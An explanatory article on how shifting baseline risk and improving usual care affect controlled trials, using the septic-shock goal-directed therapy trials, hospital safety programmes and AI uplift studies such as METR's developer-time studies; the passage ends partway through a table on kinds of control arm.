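# Evaluating safety interventions when the control group's risk or standard of care keeps changing

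## What changes when the control group's risk or care changes?

A controlled evaluation estimates an intervention's effect by comparing people or systems that receive it with others that do not. The comparator is whatever the others receive. In medicine, it may be a placebo, an older treatment or the standard of care, which is the care that patients outside the study would normally get at that time. In AI testing, it may be a model without the safeguard under study, or people who work without the AI system. In a randomised controlled trial, chance decides who goes into which group. Medical researchers have relied on such trials since the 1940s. AI developers and governments have begun to use them too, mostly in human uplift studies, which measure how access to an AI system changes what people can do.

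A study's result is a difference between two groups, so a change in either group can alter it. A drug that prevents a quarter of all heart attacks helps many people where heart attacks are common and few where better general care has already made them rare. The drug is the same in both places, but the baseline risk (the probability of the harmful outcome in the control condition) is different. Baseline risk and usual care tend to shift over years in medicine, but in AI they can shift within the months a study takes, because new models appear and people in the control group start using them.

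### Why the two groups have to run side by side

A study's estimand is the exact effect it sets out to measure. For a yes-or-no outcome, this usually compares the risk over a stated period if everyone eligible received the intervention with the risk if they all received the comparator. Nobody can observe the same person under both conditions at once, so researchers use the control group to estimate what would have happened to the intervention group under the comparator. This works only if the groups are otherwise alike, which randomisation achieves on average. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the companion to the main reporting guideline for randomised trials, randomisation balances known and unknown factors that affect the outcome and lets researchers calculate how large a difference chance alone might produce.

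Calendar time is one of those factors. Suppose the risk under usual care falls from 40% in the first year of a trial to 20% in the second for reasons unrelated to the intervention (a secular trend), and the intervention has no effect. If investigators enrol equal numbers each year and randomise half of each year's participants to each arm, they will see an average risk of 30% in both arms and correctly find no effect. If they instead fill the control arm in the first year and the intervention arm in the second, they will see risks of 40% and 20% and wrongly conclude that the intervention halves the risk.

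Outcomes in a trial can drift over time because the standard of care, the patients who enrol or the season changes, or because a pandemic arrives (Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues, 2022, *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls*). In simulations by Lee and Wason (2020, *Including non-concurrent control patients in the analysis of platform trials*), adding control patients from before a treatment entered the trial could push the false positive rate above its intended level when outcomes improved over time. Randomising patients to both arms during the same period, in a constant ratio, exposes the arms equally to the trend.

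This protection has a limit. If the intervention cuts risk by a quarter, the two-year trial above will show a risk of 30% in the control group and 22.5% in the intervention group. The difference of 7.5 percentage points is a fair average, but the benefit is 10 points in the first year and 5 in the second.

### How researchers express an effect and its uncertainty

If 40% of a trial's control group and 30% of its intervention group come to harm, the risk difference is the intervention group's risk minus the control group's, a reduction of 10 percentage points. The relative risk, or risk ratio, is the intervention group's risk divided by the control group's, which is 30/40, or 0.75, a relative reduction of 25%. The odds ratio is the intervention group's odds divided by the control group's, where odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not. Here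 it is (30/70) / (40/60), or about 0.64.

The odds ratio and the relative risk are almost equal when both risks are below about 10%, as *Pitfalls of using the risk ratio in meta‐analysis* explains, but they diverge above that. In an example from *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes*, 73.8% of people with fever got tested for malaria when rapid tests were subsidized, compared with 51% without the subsidy. The relative risk is 1.45 and the odds ratio is 2.7. Anyone who mistook the odds ratio for a relative risk would think that testing had nearly tripled.

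A confidence interval shows how precise an estimate is. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect. With 353 people in each arm, the 10-point reduction above has a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 17 points.

A trial can still find an effect that doesn't exist or miss one that does. The first mistake is called a type I error, and at the usual 5% level, about 5 of every 100 trials of useless interventions will make it. Power is the probability of detecting an effect of a stated size if the effect is real. At 80% power, about 80 of 100 such trials will detect it and 20 will miss it. Stricter protection against false positives requires more participants. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a 0.5% threshold for novel claims about AI's effects, which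 means a trial comparing rates of 40% and 30% needs about 600 people per arm instead of 353.

### Four kinds of change

Changes in baseline risk are the easiest to see. *Early computed tomography coronary angiography in patients with suspected acute coronary syndrome* reports that the investigators expected about 20% of patients to die or have another heart attack within a year, but the overall rate after the first 716 participants was 6.8%. Risk can also be higher than expected. In a trial of malaria prevention for children who had left hospital after severe anaemia, the investigators assumed 399 deaths or readmissions per 1,000 child-years across both arms, but *Malaria chemoprevention with monthly dihydroartemisinin-piperaquine for the post-discharge management of severe anaemia* reports 1,120 per 1,000 child-years in the first year. *Comparison of anticipated and actual control group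 outcomes in randomised trials* found that the control group did better than anticipated in 34 of 47 childhood cancer comparisons and worse in 12.

A difference between the planned and observed risk does not prove that risk changed over time. Planners may have used a figure from the wrong place, or recruited healthier patients than they intended. The malaria investigators had based their assumption on data from western Kenya and Malawi, and the higher rate matched newer observations from Uganda. The cause of the difference hardly matters for calculating power, but it matters a good deal for predicting next year's risk.

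In AI studies, practice alone can shift the baseline. *Principles and Guidelines* describes an eight-week coding study in which both groups improve because they keep coding. In a study of a dangerous task, where success is the harmful outcome, the same improvement would raise the baseline risk.

A change in standard practice alters what the control group receives. *The need for a large-scale trial of fibrate therapy in diabetes* describes the design of FIELD, a trial of the lipid-lowering drug fenofibrate. Reviewers who rechecked the trial's statistical power in 2002 had to allow for participants who had started other cholesterol treatment outside the protocol.

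METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran two studies of how long software developers took over tasks when they could and could not use AI (METR, 2026). In the first, in early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. In the second, begun in August 2025, returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. By then many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said that they held back some tasks for that reason. METR calls the new data an unreliable signal and thinks the estimate probably understates the time saved. Because working without AI, the control condition, had gone from ordinary to unwelcome for many developers, the difference between the two results does not measure how much AI tools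 had improved.

The intervention itself can change while its name stays the same. Lee and Wason list a learning curve among trial staff as one cause of trends. For example, a surgeon may perform a new technique better in the hundredth operation than in the fifth. With AI, the change can be invisible. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who had run or were running human uplift studies. One had noticed that a model with the same name was refusing many more requests than when the team designed its experiment. The team no longer had access to the earlier snapshot, a fixed version of the model that it could have run again.

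Finally, researchers may change how they measure the outcome, or the old measurement may stop working. The FIELD committee found that too few participants were dying of coronary disease to give a useful answer, so in December 2002 it widened the primary outcome to include non-fatal heart attacks. The reviewers behind that decision did not know who had received the drug, which guards against choosing an outcome because it favors the drug. The revised result still addresses a different question from the original one. METR had trouble measuring time because some developers ran an AI agent on one task while they worked on another, and then found it hard to report how long either had taken.

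These kinds of change can overlap or occur together. *Principles and Guidelines* classes a redesigned AI interface as a change of instrument, but the redesign also changes what the treated group receives, so in a comparison it is also a change in the intervention. In FIELD, several changes occurred at once. A low death rate weakens a trial by itself, and treatment outside the protocol can weaken it further by making the two arms more alike.

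### Change during a study, and change after it

When a change occurs during a study, the main question is whether it reaches both arms equally. Paskov and colleagues apply this to model updates. If participants use different versions at the same time, the treatment no longer has one definition and the causal comparison may be invalid. If everyone gets the update at the same time, the comparison may still be valid, but the study then estimates the effect of access to a changing system over a certain number of weeks, rather than the effect of any single version.

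A public model release is a harder case because it happens outside the study and is in principle open to everyone, but mostly changes the control group, since the treated group already has AI. *Principles and Guidelines* gives the example of control participants who start using a newly released tool outside the protocol. Randomisation still balanced the participants across the two groups, but the difference between what the groups received has shrunk, and a small estimated effect may reflect that.

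A study's data can't show changes that happen between its end and the decision it informs, so even a correct analysis can give an out-of-date answer. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed described this mismatch in safety work: a study measures how well people perform with an AI system now, while the decision-maker wants to know how well they would perform after a few more years of learning to use such systems. Repeating the study on a newer model is slow and expensive because it requires recruiting new participants. Shorter studies leave less time for conditions to change while they run, but they don't prevent changes afterwards from making the results out of date.

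*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes a template for stating results. Each claim should include the population and task, the kind of AI access, the effect size with its interval, the comparator, the study period, and a statement that any broader claim needs more evidence. The template lets later readers check which of a result's conditions still hold, though it cannot keep the result current.

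### What a lower baseline risk does to a trial

The cost of a wrong baseline is easy to calculate. For two arms of equal size, a two-sided 5% level and 80% power, the approximate number of people needed in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the risk in the control group and p₂ the risk with the intervention. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The square brackets hold the random variation in the two groups, and the bottom line is the squared difference that the trial has to detect.

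For planned risks of 40% and 30%, this gives 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 353 people per arm. If the true control risk is 20% and the intervention still cuts risk by a quarter, to 15%, the trial needs 7.84 × 0.2875 / 0.0025, or about 902 people per arm. Halving the difference would by itself quadruple the number, but the variation also falls, from 0.45 to 0.2875, which offsets part of the increase. With 353 people per arm, the trial has only about 42% power, so it will probably miss the effect even though the relative reduction in risk is as large as planned.

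A higher baseline risk reduces the number of people needed. With risks of 60% in the control group and 45% in the intervention group, about 170 people per arm would be enough, and 353 would give about 98% power.

All of this assumes that the relative risk stays at 0.75. Other assumptions give quite different answers for the same fall in control risk from 40% to 20%:

| What stays constant | Risk with the intervention | Risk difference | Needed per arm | Power with 353 per arm |
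|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative risk of 0.75 | 15% | 5 points | 902 | 42% |
| Odds ratio of 0.64 | 13.8% | 6.2 points | 578 | 59% |
| Risk difference of 10 points | 10% | 10 points | 196 | 96% |

The drop was steeper in the coronary angiography trial. The investigators had planned for 2,424 patients, enough to detect a fall from 20% to 15% with 90% power. They would have needed roughly 7,000 to detect the same 25% relative reduction with the same power at an overall rate of 6.8%. Recruitment was also slow, and they settled on 1,735 patients, 80% power and an absolute reduction of 3.4 points, which is a relative reduction of 40% or more at such low rates. The revised trial was therefore powered for a much larger relative effect than the original and could easily miss a 25% reduction.

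Some trialists calculate in advance how different event rates would affect a trial's power. *A pragmatic randomized controlled trial of multi-dose oral ondansetron for pediatric gastroenteritis* bases its sample size of 784 children on a control risk of 30% and a 10-percentage-point reduction with the anti-vomiting drug, then tabulates the power that sample would give under other event rates.

### Relative and absolute effects

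In the worked example, the relative reduction is 25% at both baselines. Per 1,000 people, though, the intervention prevents 100 cases of harm when the control risk is 40% and 50 when it is 20%. At a control risk of 0.4%, it would prevent one. Whether the intervention is worth its cost and side effects depends on these absolute numbers, which change whenever the baseline does.

*Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* recommends reporting both relative and absolute effects. It notes that relative effects are generally more stable across baseline risks and so transfer better to other settings, but on their own they can make a benefit look large when the outcome is rare. The reviews cited in *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* found both measures in only 8% to 20% of trials.

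The claim that relative effects are "generally more stable" is an observation about past trials. Wang, Boissel and Nony (2009) point out in *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment* that neither a constant relative risk nor a constant odds ratio has a theoretical basis. Their model, which allows a treatment to do harm as well as good, suggests that people at moderate risk benefit more than those at either extreme. This is a hypothesis, but it is reason enough to check the assumption that a 25% reduction would carry over to a population at half the risk.

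The choice of scale also affects corrections for time trends. In the worked example, risk halves in both groups, so the trends are equal on the relative scale. But risk falls by 20 percentage points in the control group and 15 in the other, so the trends are unequal on the absolute scale. They are also unequal on the odds scale. Bofill Roig and colleagues found that a correction that assumes equal trends on the odds scale can produce too many false positives when the trends are equal only on some other scale.

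Researchers can test whether the relative effect is constant by estimating it separately at low and high baseline risk, or early and late in the trial, and checking whether the estimates differ by more than chance would explain. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* calls this a test of interaction and warns against the common shortcut of inferring a difference because the effect was significant in one subgroup but not the other. The interaction test has low power, however. If a trial has 80% power to detect its main effect and is split into two equal subgroups, the test has only about a 29% chance of detecting a difference between them as large as the main effect.

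## Why can a promising intervention show no benefit once usual care has improved?

In septic shock, the body's reaction to an infection lowers blood pressure so far that organs no longer get enough oxygen. Hospitals treat it with antibiotics, intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. In 2001, a trial at one hospital in Detroit suggested that a strict protocol for the first six hours could save about one extra patient in six. Three much larger trials, published in 2014 and 2015, found no benefit. Usual care had changed by then, but so had the patients enrolled, and the first trial may also have overestimated the benefit.

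### One positive trial, then three null ones

Under the protocol, called early goal-directed therapy, staff place a catheter in a large vein near the heart to measure the pressure there and the oxygen left in the returning blood. *Evolution of Sepsis Management in the Emergency Department* (Mansoor, Ghassan and colleagues, 2026) lists the targets. Staff give fluids until the venous pressure reaches 8 to 12 mmHg, then add drugs if mean arterial pressure is still below 65 mmHg. If the oxygen saturation in the vein stays below 70%, they transfuse red blood cells and, if necessary, give dobutamine, which makes the heart pump harder.

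Emanuel Rivers and colleagues reported the Detroit trial in *Early goal-directed therapy in the treatment of severe sepsis and septic shock* (2001). They randomised 263 patients, 130 to the protocol and 133 to standard therapy. In hospital, 30.5% of the protocol group died, compared with 46.5% of the control group. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign, which writes international guidelines, adopted the protocol in 2004, but many hospitals hesitated to use it. Mouncey, Osborn and colleagues (2015), in *Trial of early, goal-directed resuscitation for septic shock*, mention doubts about evidence from a single centre and about the protocol's complexity, risks and demands on staff and equipment.

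Three teams then repeated the comparison, with methods similar enough that they could later pool their data. ProCESS ran in 31 academic emergency departments in the United States. *Management of septic shock* (Cabrera and Pinsky, 2015) describes the trial's three arms: the full protocol, a simpler protocol that did not require the central catheter, and usual care, in which the treating doctors made all the decisions. ARISE compared the full protocol with usual care in 51 hospitals, 45 of them in Australia and New Zealand. ProMISe, reported by Mouncey and colleagues, did the same in 56 English hospitals that did not routinely use the protocol's continuous oxygen monitoring.

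The main outcome was death in hospital in Detroit, death in hospital by day 60 in ProCESS, and death anywhere by day 90 in ARISE and ProMISe, so their death rates are not directly comparable. *Early goal-directed resuscitation of patients with septic shock* (Gupta, Hartigan and colleagues, 2015) puts 60-day mortality in Detroit's two arms at 44.3% and 56.9%, a gap of 12.6 percentage points, compared with 16 for death in hospital. For ARISE, the size of each arm comes from Washington University Emergency Medicine's *Critical Review Form* (2018), and the hospital mortality comes from *Early goal-directed therapy in severe sepsis and septic shock* (Nguyen, Jaehne and colleagues, 2016).

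| Trial and enrolment | Patients randomised | Died in hospital | Died by day 60 | Died by day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detroit, 1997–2000 | Protocol 130, standard care 133 | 30.5% v 46.5% | 44.3% v 56.9% | – |
| ProCESS, 2008–2013 | Protocol 439, simpler protocol 446, usual care 456 | 21.0% v 18.2% v 18.9% (by day 60) | – | No significant difference |
| ARISE, 2008–2014 | Protocol 796, usual care 804 | 14.5% v 15.7% | – | 18.6% v 18.8% |
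| ProMISe, 2011–2014 | Protocol 630, usual care 630 | 25.6% v 24.6% | – | 29.5% v 29.2% |

Far fewer patients died than the investigators had expected, so all three trials lost power. The ProCESS team had planned for a control risk of 30% to 46%, the ARISE team for 38% at 90 days and the ProMISe team for 40%. According to Mouncey and colleagues, the relative risk of death by day 90 was 0.94 in ProCESS (95% interval 0.77 to 1.15), 0.98 in ARISE (0.80 to 1.21) and 1.01 in ProMISe (0.85 to 1.20). A modest benefit remains possible. The protocol cut hospital deaths by about a third in Detroit, but the ProMISe interval for hospital deaths, from a 14% reduction to a 26% increase, is not consistent with a benefit that large, at least in England.

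### How much of the protocol had become usual care

Nguyen and colleagues compared the patients and treatment in all four trials. Rivers co-wrote their review and had a stake in defending his result, but the figures are useful. Each cell below lists the full-protocol arm first and the usual-care arm second. A higher APACHE II score means a sicker patient.

| | Detroit | ProCESS | ARISE | ProMISe |
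|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid from arrival to hour 6 (ml) | 4,981 / 3,499 | 5,059 / 4,362 | 4,479 / 4,304 | 4,216 / 3,987 |
| APACHE II score at enrolment | 21.4 / 20.4 | 20.8 / 20.7 | 15.4 / 15.8 | 18.7 / 18.0 |
| Hospital mortality predicted from the score | 40.3% / 36.9% | 38.2% / 37.9% | 21.0% / 21.0% | 30.2% / 29.1% |
| Actual hospital mortality | 30.5% / 46.5% | 21.0% / 18.9% | 14.5% / 15.7% | 25.6% / 24.6% |

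In Detroit, the protocol group received almost 1.5 litres more fluid than the control group. The gap was smaller in the later trials, at 0.7 litres in ProCESS and about 0.2 litres in the other two, partly because usual-care patients now received 0.5 to 0.9 litres more than Detroit's controls had. Much of that fluid came early. ProMISe patients had received about two litres before randomisation, so a count that starts at randomisation leaves out half of their fluid.

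Patients also received antibiotics early. Every ProMISe patient had started them before randomisation, and so had more than 75% of ProCESS patients, according to 52 in 52, an online summary of the trial. Gupta and colleagues note that the median time from arrival to antibiotics in ARISE was 70 minutes in the protocol group and 67 in the usual-care group. Doctors also placed central catheters in 51% to 62% of usual-care patients across the three trials.

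Continuous oxygen monitoring had not spread in the same way. In ProMISe, 87% of the protocol group received the catheter used for it, compared with 2 of 625 patients under usual care. Protocol patients were also more likely to receive dobutamine (18.1% v 3.8%) and red-cell transfusions (8.8% v 3.8%). So the arms differed mainly in monitoring and the treatment it triggered. Most patients in both arms had early fluids and antibiotics. The later trials tested whether the rest of the protocol added any benefit to these treatments, and found no sign that it did.

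Levy's *Early goal-directed therapy* (2014) credits the Detroit trial and the guidelines that followed it with changing usual care. If this is right, the protocol's early success helped remove the conditions in which it had worked. But the evidence that care changed is much stronger than the evidence for why it changed. Gupta and colleagues point out that hospitals in Australia and New Zealand did not typically follow the guideline protocol, and that they gave less fluid and started blood-pressure drugs sooner than it recommended. ARISE nonetheless had the lowest mortality of the four trials. Anthony Delaney, an ARISE investigator writing in Yealy, Huang and colleagues' *Recognizing and managing sepsis* (2015), calls the reasons for the fall in sepsis deaths "not entirely clear".

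If usual care already included the protocol's useful parts, the protocol should have helped more in hospitals where usual care was less structured. The ProMISe team also planned a test of this and found no significant difference in effect by degree of structure. This is only slight evidence against the explanation, because interaction tests have low power and even the least structured hospitals had given every trial patient antibiotics.

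### Whether Detroit's patients were sicker

ARISE patients were clearly less ill than Detroit's by APACHE II score, and ProMISe patients were somewhat less ill, but ProCESS patients scored almost the same as Detroit's. Based on these scores, about 38% of the ProCESS usual-care group were expected to die in hospital, but 18.9% did. In Detroit's control group, 36.9% were expected to die and 46.5% did. Differences in severity could therefore explain much of the mortality gap between Detroit and ARISE, but the scores don't explain the gap between Detroit and ProCESS.

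Other measurements suggest that the score missed differences between the trials' patients. Blood lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen, averaged 7.7 and 6.9 mmol per litre in Detroit's two arms and 4.8 to 5.0 in ProCESS. About 53% of Detroit's patients were on a ventilator in the first six hours, compared with 22% to 26% in ProCESS. Venous oxygen differed even more. Detroit's patients started at about 49%, far below the 70% target, while the averages in the later trials were 70% to 72%. Nguyen and colleagues infer that about half of the later patients had already reached the target the protocol was meant to help them reach.

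Milder illness is hard to distinguish from earlier treatment, because fluids raise blood pressure and can improve the oxygen reading. In ProMISe, staff took the first oxygen reading about an hour after randomisation, when patients had already had two litres of fluid. A reading of 70% could come from a patient who was never very ill or from one whose treatment was working. Differences in entry rules add to the difficulty. The later trials generally accepted patients whose blood pressure was still low after one litre of fluid, whereas the Detroit team used 20 to 30 ml per kilogram, or 1.4 to 2.1 litres for a person of 70 kg. The larger dose might have raised some of the later patients' blood pressure enough that they would not have qualified in Detroit.

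If illness severity were the main explanation, the sickest patients in the later trials should have benefited. In ARISE, patients with APACHE II scores above 25 showed no benefit, but there were only 69 of them. In ProMISe, the effect did not differ significantly by severity or time to randomisation. These subgroups are too small to rule out a benefit for very sick patients who reach hospital untreated.

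### Whether the first estimate was too high

The Detroit investigators planned for 260 patients, enough to detect a 15-percentage-point fall in mortality with 80% power, according to The Bottom Line's *Rivers*, a summary of the trial. They found a fall of 16 points. With about 130 patients per arm, the 95% confidence interval around that difference runs from roughly 4 to 28 points. 2 Minute Medicine's *The Rivers trial* gives a relative risk of 0.58, with an equally imprecise interval of 0.38 to 0.87.

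A trial of this size can reach significance only if the observed difference is about 12 points or more. If the true benefit had been 8 points, the difference ProMISe was designed to detect, any significant result in Detroit would have been an overestimate. A striking finding from one small trial is more likely to overestimate the benefit than to underestimate it, though this doesn't prove that the Detroit result was inflated.

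The control group's mortality was also almost 10 points higher than its severity scores predicted. Gupta and colleagues suspect that health problems linked to poverty and delays in treatment explain the difference. Nguyen and colleagues reply that a review of 52 studies (166,479 patients) found the same average mortality for septic shock, 46.5%. That makes Detroit's figure less odd, but an average over two decades and many countries is a poor guide to the mortality one emergency department should have expected.

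Nguyen and colleagues also cite dozens of studies in which mortality fell after hospitals adopted the protocol. Most were not randomised, and many compared patients before and after adoption, at a time when sepsis mortality was falling anyway.

No later trial can settle how large the benefit was in Detroit, because repeating the original comparison would require investigators to withhold early fluids and antibiotics from the control group. Cabrera and Pinsky do not think that ProCESS undermines the Detroit trial, and Mansoor and colleagues attribute the different results mainly to changes in care. The treatment data support them. The Detroit trial probably also overestimated the benefit somewhat, which would help explain why even a small benefit has been so hard to find.

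### The rising tide

Usual care can also improve during studies of hospital safety programmes, as it has in sepsis. Chen, Hemming and colleagues (2015) call this a "rising tide" in *Secular trends and evaluation of complex interventions*. Public alarm about a problem such as hospital infections prompts researchers to test a programme against it and hospitals everywhere to act. The parts of such a programme are often familiar and can be used without a licence. Control hospitals therefore improve during the study, and the difference between the groups shrinks.

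Better usual care shrinks a programme's measured benefit when both prevent the same infections, or when extra effort brings smaller and smaller gains. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 patients catch an infection and good hygiene can prevent 60 of those infections. In a hospital that has done nothing, a hygiene programme could prevent all 60. If hospitals without the programme have already prevented 50, the programme can prevent at most 10 more. If each measure instead prevented a fixed number of infections regardless of what else a hospital did, the difference between hospitals with and without the programme would not shrink as usual care improved.

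Chen and colleagues apply the idea to four studies. One of them, MERIT, was a cluster randomised trial, in which researchers randomised whole hospitals. The other three were controlled before-and-after studies, which compare changes at intervention and control sites without randomising them.

| Study | Intervention | Change with the intervention | Change in the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer Patients Initiative phase 2 (SPI2), 2007–2009 | Safety programme across whole English hospitals | Better nursing observations and more use of hand-washing materials | Improved at a similar rate |
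| Critical Pathways, from 1993 | Set steps of care for three kinds of surgery at a Boston hospital | Significantly shorter stays for all three | Significantly shorter stays for all three |
| EQHIV | 16-month improvement programme in HIV clinics | Patients with a suppressed virus rose from 41% to 52% | Rose from 44% to 50% (p = 0.18 for the difference) |
| MERIT | Emergency teams for deteriorating patients | Serious events fell by 0.39 per 1,000 admissions, from 6.6 | Fell by 1.41 per 1,000, from 7.1 (p = 0.30 for the difference) |

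In MERIT, serious events were cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care. The result was similar in Matching Michigan, an English programme to reduce bloodstream infections from central catheters. Infections fell, but not significantly faster than the trend at the time.

### Telling a system-wide trend from contamination and bias

Chen and colleagues consider the same improvement in places outside the study to be the best evidence of a secular trend. During SPI2, hospitals across England used more hand-washing materials and had fewer infections. In the United States, the average hospital stay fell from 9.1 days in 1990 to 7.8 in 1995 and 7.0 in 1999, a period that covers the Critical Pathways years. The evidence of a secular trend is weaker for MERIT because it comes from a registry to which only about 30% of intensive care units had supplied the relevant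 data.

The next best sign is a trend that began in both groups before the intervention. Two years of earlier data from the Boston hospital and its neighbours showed that stays were already getting shorter. For MERIT, Chen and colleagues point to an earlier study that found 26 serious events per 1,000 admissions, about four times the rate at the start of the trial. But the two studies may have covered different hospitals or counted events differently.

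Interviews can show why staff changed their practices. At the Boston control hospitals, for example, staff described competitive pressure to shorten stays. Press articles and government reports are the weakest evidence, since they show that people were worried about a problem but not that anyone had reduced it.

The main rival explanation is contamination, which broadly means any exposure of the control group to the intervention or something equivalent. Chen and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for practices that spread from intervention sites to control sites within a study, which can happen only after the investigators have assigned the sites. A secular trend also reaches sites outside the study and may start before the study does. Under the narrower definition, the spread of early sepsis treatment before 2008 was part of a trend, even if the Detroit trial helped to cause it. A public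 AI model that control participants start using on their own would also count as a trend.

If the programme leaked to the controls, the study underestimates its effect compared with the care they would otherwise have had. If the controls improved only because of a wider trend, the comparison with current care is still valid. In SPI2, a leak is very unlikely because researchers chose the control hospitals afterwards and took the data from case notes and routine records, so staff could not have known at the time that they were controls. In MERIT, control hospitals agreed not to publicise the emergency teams or change how their cardiac arrest teams worked. In EQHIV, control clinics reported far fewer improvement projects than intervention clinics, which makes a large leak unlikely.

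Bias can also make controls seem to improve. Researchers may pick unusually motivated control sites, or sites with more room to improve. Hospitals may start recording an outcome differently. Poorly performing sites may drop out, which is a concern in EQHIV because only 25 of the 40 selected control clinics supplied enough data. If the missing 15 were the worst, the remaining controls would look better than the full group, and the comparison would understate the programme's benefit. EQHIV is also the least convincing null result of the four, because viral suppression rose by 5 points more with the programme than without it, and a larger study might have found that difference significant.

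### "Adds nothing here" and "never worked"

Chen and colleagues separate two uses of a null result. A manager deciding whether to buy a programme needs to know whether it improves on what the hospital already does. If the study was large enough to detect a worthwhile gain and found none, the manager has an answer, whatever the controls were doing. But a researcher still cannot tell whether the programme can work at all, because the study did not estimate its effect in hospitals where nothing else is improving.

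For English hospitals, Mouncey and colleagues put the chance that the sepsis protocol was cost-effective at below 20%, which is a good reason not to require it there. They also warn that their data may not apply where mortality is higher. In a hospital where patients wait hours for fluids and antibiotics, the full protocol might well save lives. Faster fluids and antibiotics alone might save as many, and no trial discussed here compares the two in such a hospital.

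The same reasoning can be used to defend a programme that never worked. If a useless programme runs while every hospital is improving, both groups will improve equally, as they would if the controls had caught up with a useful one. All the positive evidence that Chen and colleagues ask for concerns the trend, so it can show that hospitals were improving but not that the programme would have helped without that improvement. In MERIT, for example, the control hospitals improved slightly more than those with emergency teams, though the difference could easily be chance. An ineffective intervention would explain that result at least as well as a secular trend.

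Supporters who claim that a programme once worked need separate evidence that it helped under the older conditions. Early goal-directed therapy has some from one randomised trial, though it is imprecise. Supporters should also be able to show that controls had adopted the parts believed to work, and that the programme helped more at sites where usual care was worse at the start. If a study large enough to detect that difference shows no greater benefit at those sites, improved usual care is not a good explanation for the programme's lack of benefit.

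An intervention can still show a benefit while usual care is improving. Chen and colleagues cite a study of team training for operating-room staff that found a significant fall in surgical deaths, even though annual mortality in the control group fell by 7%. Supporters who attribute a programme's lack of measured benefit to better usual care therefore have to explain why it could not show a benefit under similar conditions.

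Evaluating an intervention while usual care improves is easier if researchers plan for the trend. Chen and colleagues recommend choosing some outcomes that national databases also record, measuring both groups several times before the intervention starts, and adjusting the sample size for the expected improvement. They also suggest staggered rollouts, which let researchers estimate the trend and the intervention's effect together. If researchers calculate that the control group will soon have little room to improve, the funder can decide not to run the study.

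## Should the control arm stay fixed or follow current practice?

When a better treatment arrives partway through a trial, the investigators have to decide whether the control group should get it. Keeping the original control care preserves the planned comparison, but doctors outside the trial may soon stop treating patients that way. Updating it keeps the trial relevant, but the intervention then has to improve on better care. The right choice depends on which effect the investigators want to estimate.

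### Three possible estimands

The effect against starting care is the difference the intervention would make if all other treatment stayed as it was when the trial opened. This may be enough for researchers who want to know whether the intervention works at all, and for hospitals that still give the older care.

The effect against evolving care is the average difference between the arms while the trial ran, with each participant compared with others treated at about the same time. Most long trials that leave other treatment to the doctors estimate this effect, whether or not the investigators intended it.

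The effect against future care is the difference the intervention would make after a regulator or hospital decides to use it. Decision-makers usually want to know this effect, but to estimate it they must either assume that care will stay as it was at the end of the trial or predict how it will change.

### What the protocol should specify

Drug regulators share a framework for such choices, the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019) from ICH, the international council that harmonises technical requirements for medicines. The framework requires investigators to define the treatments they are comparing, the population, the outcome and the measure that summarises the difference, such as a risk difference. They must also say how they will handle intercurrent events, which happen after treatment starts and affect what an outcome means or whether it exists.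 One of ICH's examples is a change in a patient's background therapy.

ICH describes five strategies for intercurrent events, two of which matter most here. Under a treatment policy strategy, analysts use every participant's outcome, whether or not that person took an additional treatment, and count any additional treatment as part of what they are comparing. This strategy suits estimating the intervention's effect against evolving care. Under a hypothetical strategy, analysts estimate what would have happened without the additional treatment. ICH gives the example of a medicine that investigators must make available for ethical reasons, although they want to know the intervention's effect without it. Once a new standard of care has arrived, the effect against the care in use at the start of the trial is hypothetical in this sense, so analysts have to replace real outcomes with predictions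 based on assumptions that can be hard to justify.

Small differences in how a protocol defines the treatment determine what counts as an intercurrent event. Suppose the protocol defines it as drug A added to background therapy B, with B dosed as required. Changing the dose of B is then part of the treatment, but adding a new drug C is an intercurrent event. If the definition also allows additional medication as required, it covers C too. If it names only A, changing B and adding C are both intercurrent events.

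The attributes that ICH lists still leave a gap because they don't include calendar time. A participant who was already in the trial when C became standard experiences a change in treatment, while someone who joins a month later receives C from the first day. A protocol can therefore deal correctly with every intercurrent event and still average over two different comparators. The protocol for a long trial should also specify whose standard of care applies, who may change it, how staff will record the date of any change, and whether the investigators will report results by period.

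### Why a single average misleads

Take an invented trial with 1,000 people in each arm. Halfway through, a new standard enters both arms.

| Period | Control risk | Intervention risk | Reduction in risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 30% | 20% | 10 points (4.7 to 15.3) |
| After the change | 20% | 19% | 1 point (−3.9 to 5.9) |
| Whole trial | 25% | 19.5% | 5.5 points (1.9 to 9.1) |

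The average is statistically significant, and a hospital that relied on it would expect to prevent 55 cases of harm per 1,000 people. Under current care, the best estimate is 10 per 1,000, and the data do not rule out that the intervention does harm.

The average also depends on how quickly people joined. It would have been 7.75 points if three-quarters of them had enrolled before the change, and 3.25 if only a quarter had. Recruitment speed is unrelated to how well the intervention works, so the investigators need to report each period separately.

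Separate results for each period will often be inconclusive. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a trial needs about 290 people per arm to detect a fall from 30% to 20% with 80% power, and about 24,600 per arm to detect a fall from 20% to 19%. An inconclusive result for the current period is still more useful to a hospital than a precise average that applies to neither period.

The risk is 20% both under the old care with the intervention and under the new standard without it. The two may be substitutes, in which case a hospital might reasonably choose the cheaper one. The trial cannot establish this, because nobody randomised people between them and patients in the two periods may have differed in other ways.

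### Four kinds of control

The sample sizes below come from the same invented trial.

| Control | Validity | Sample size | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
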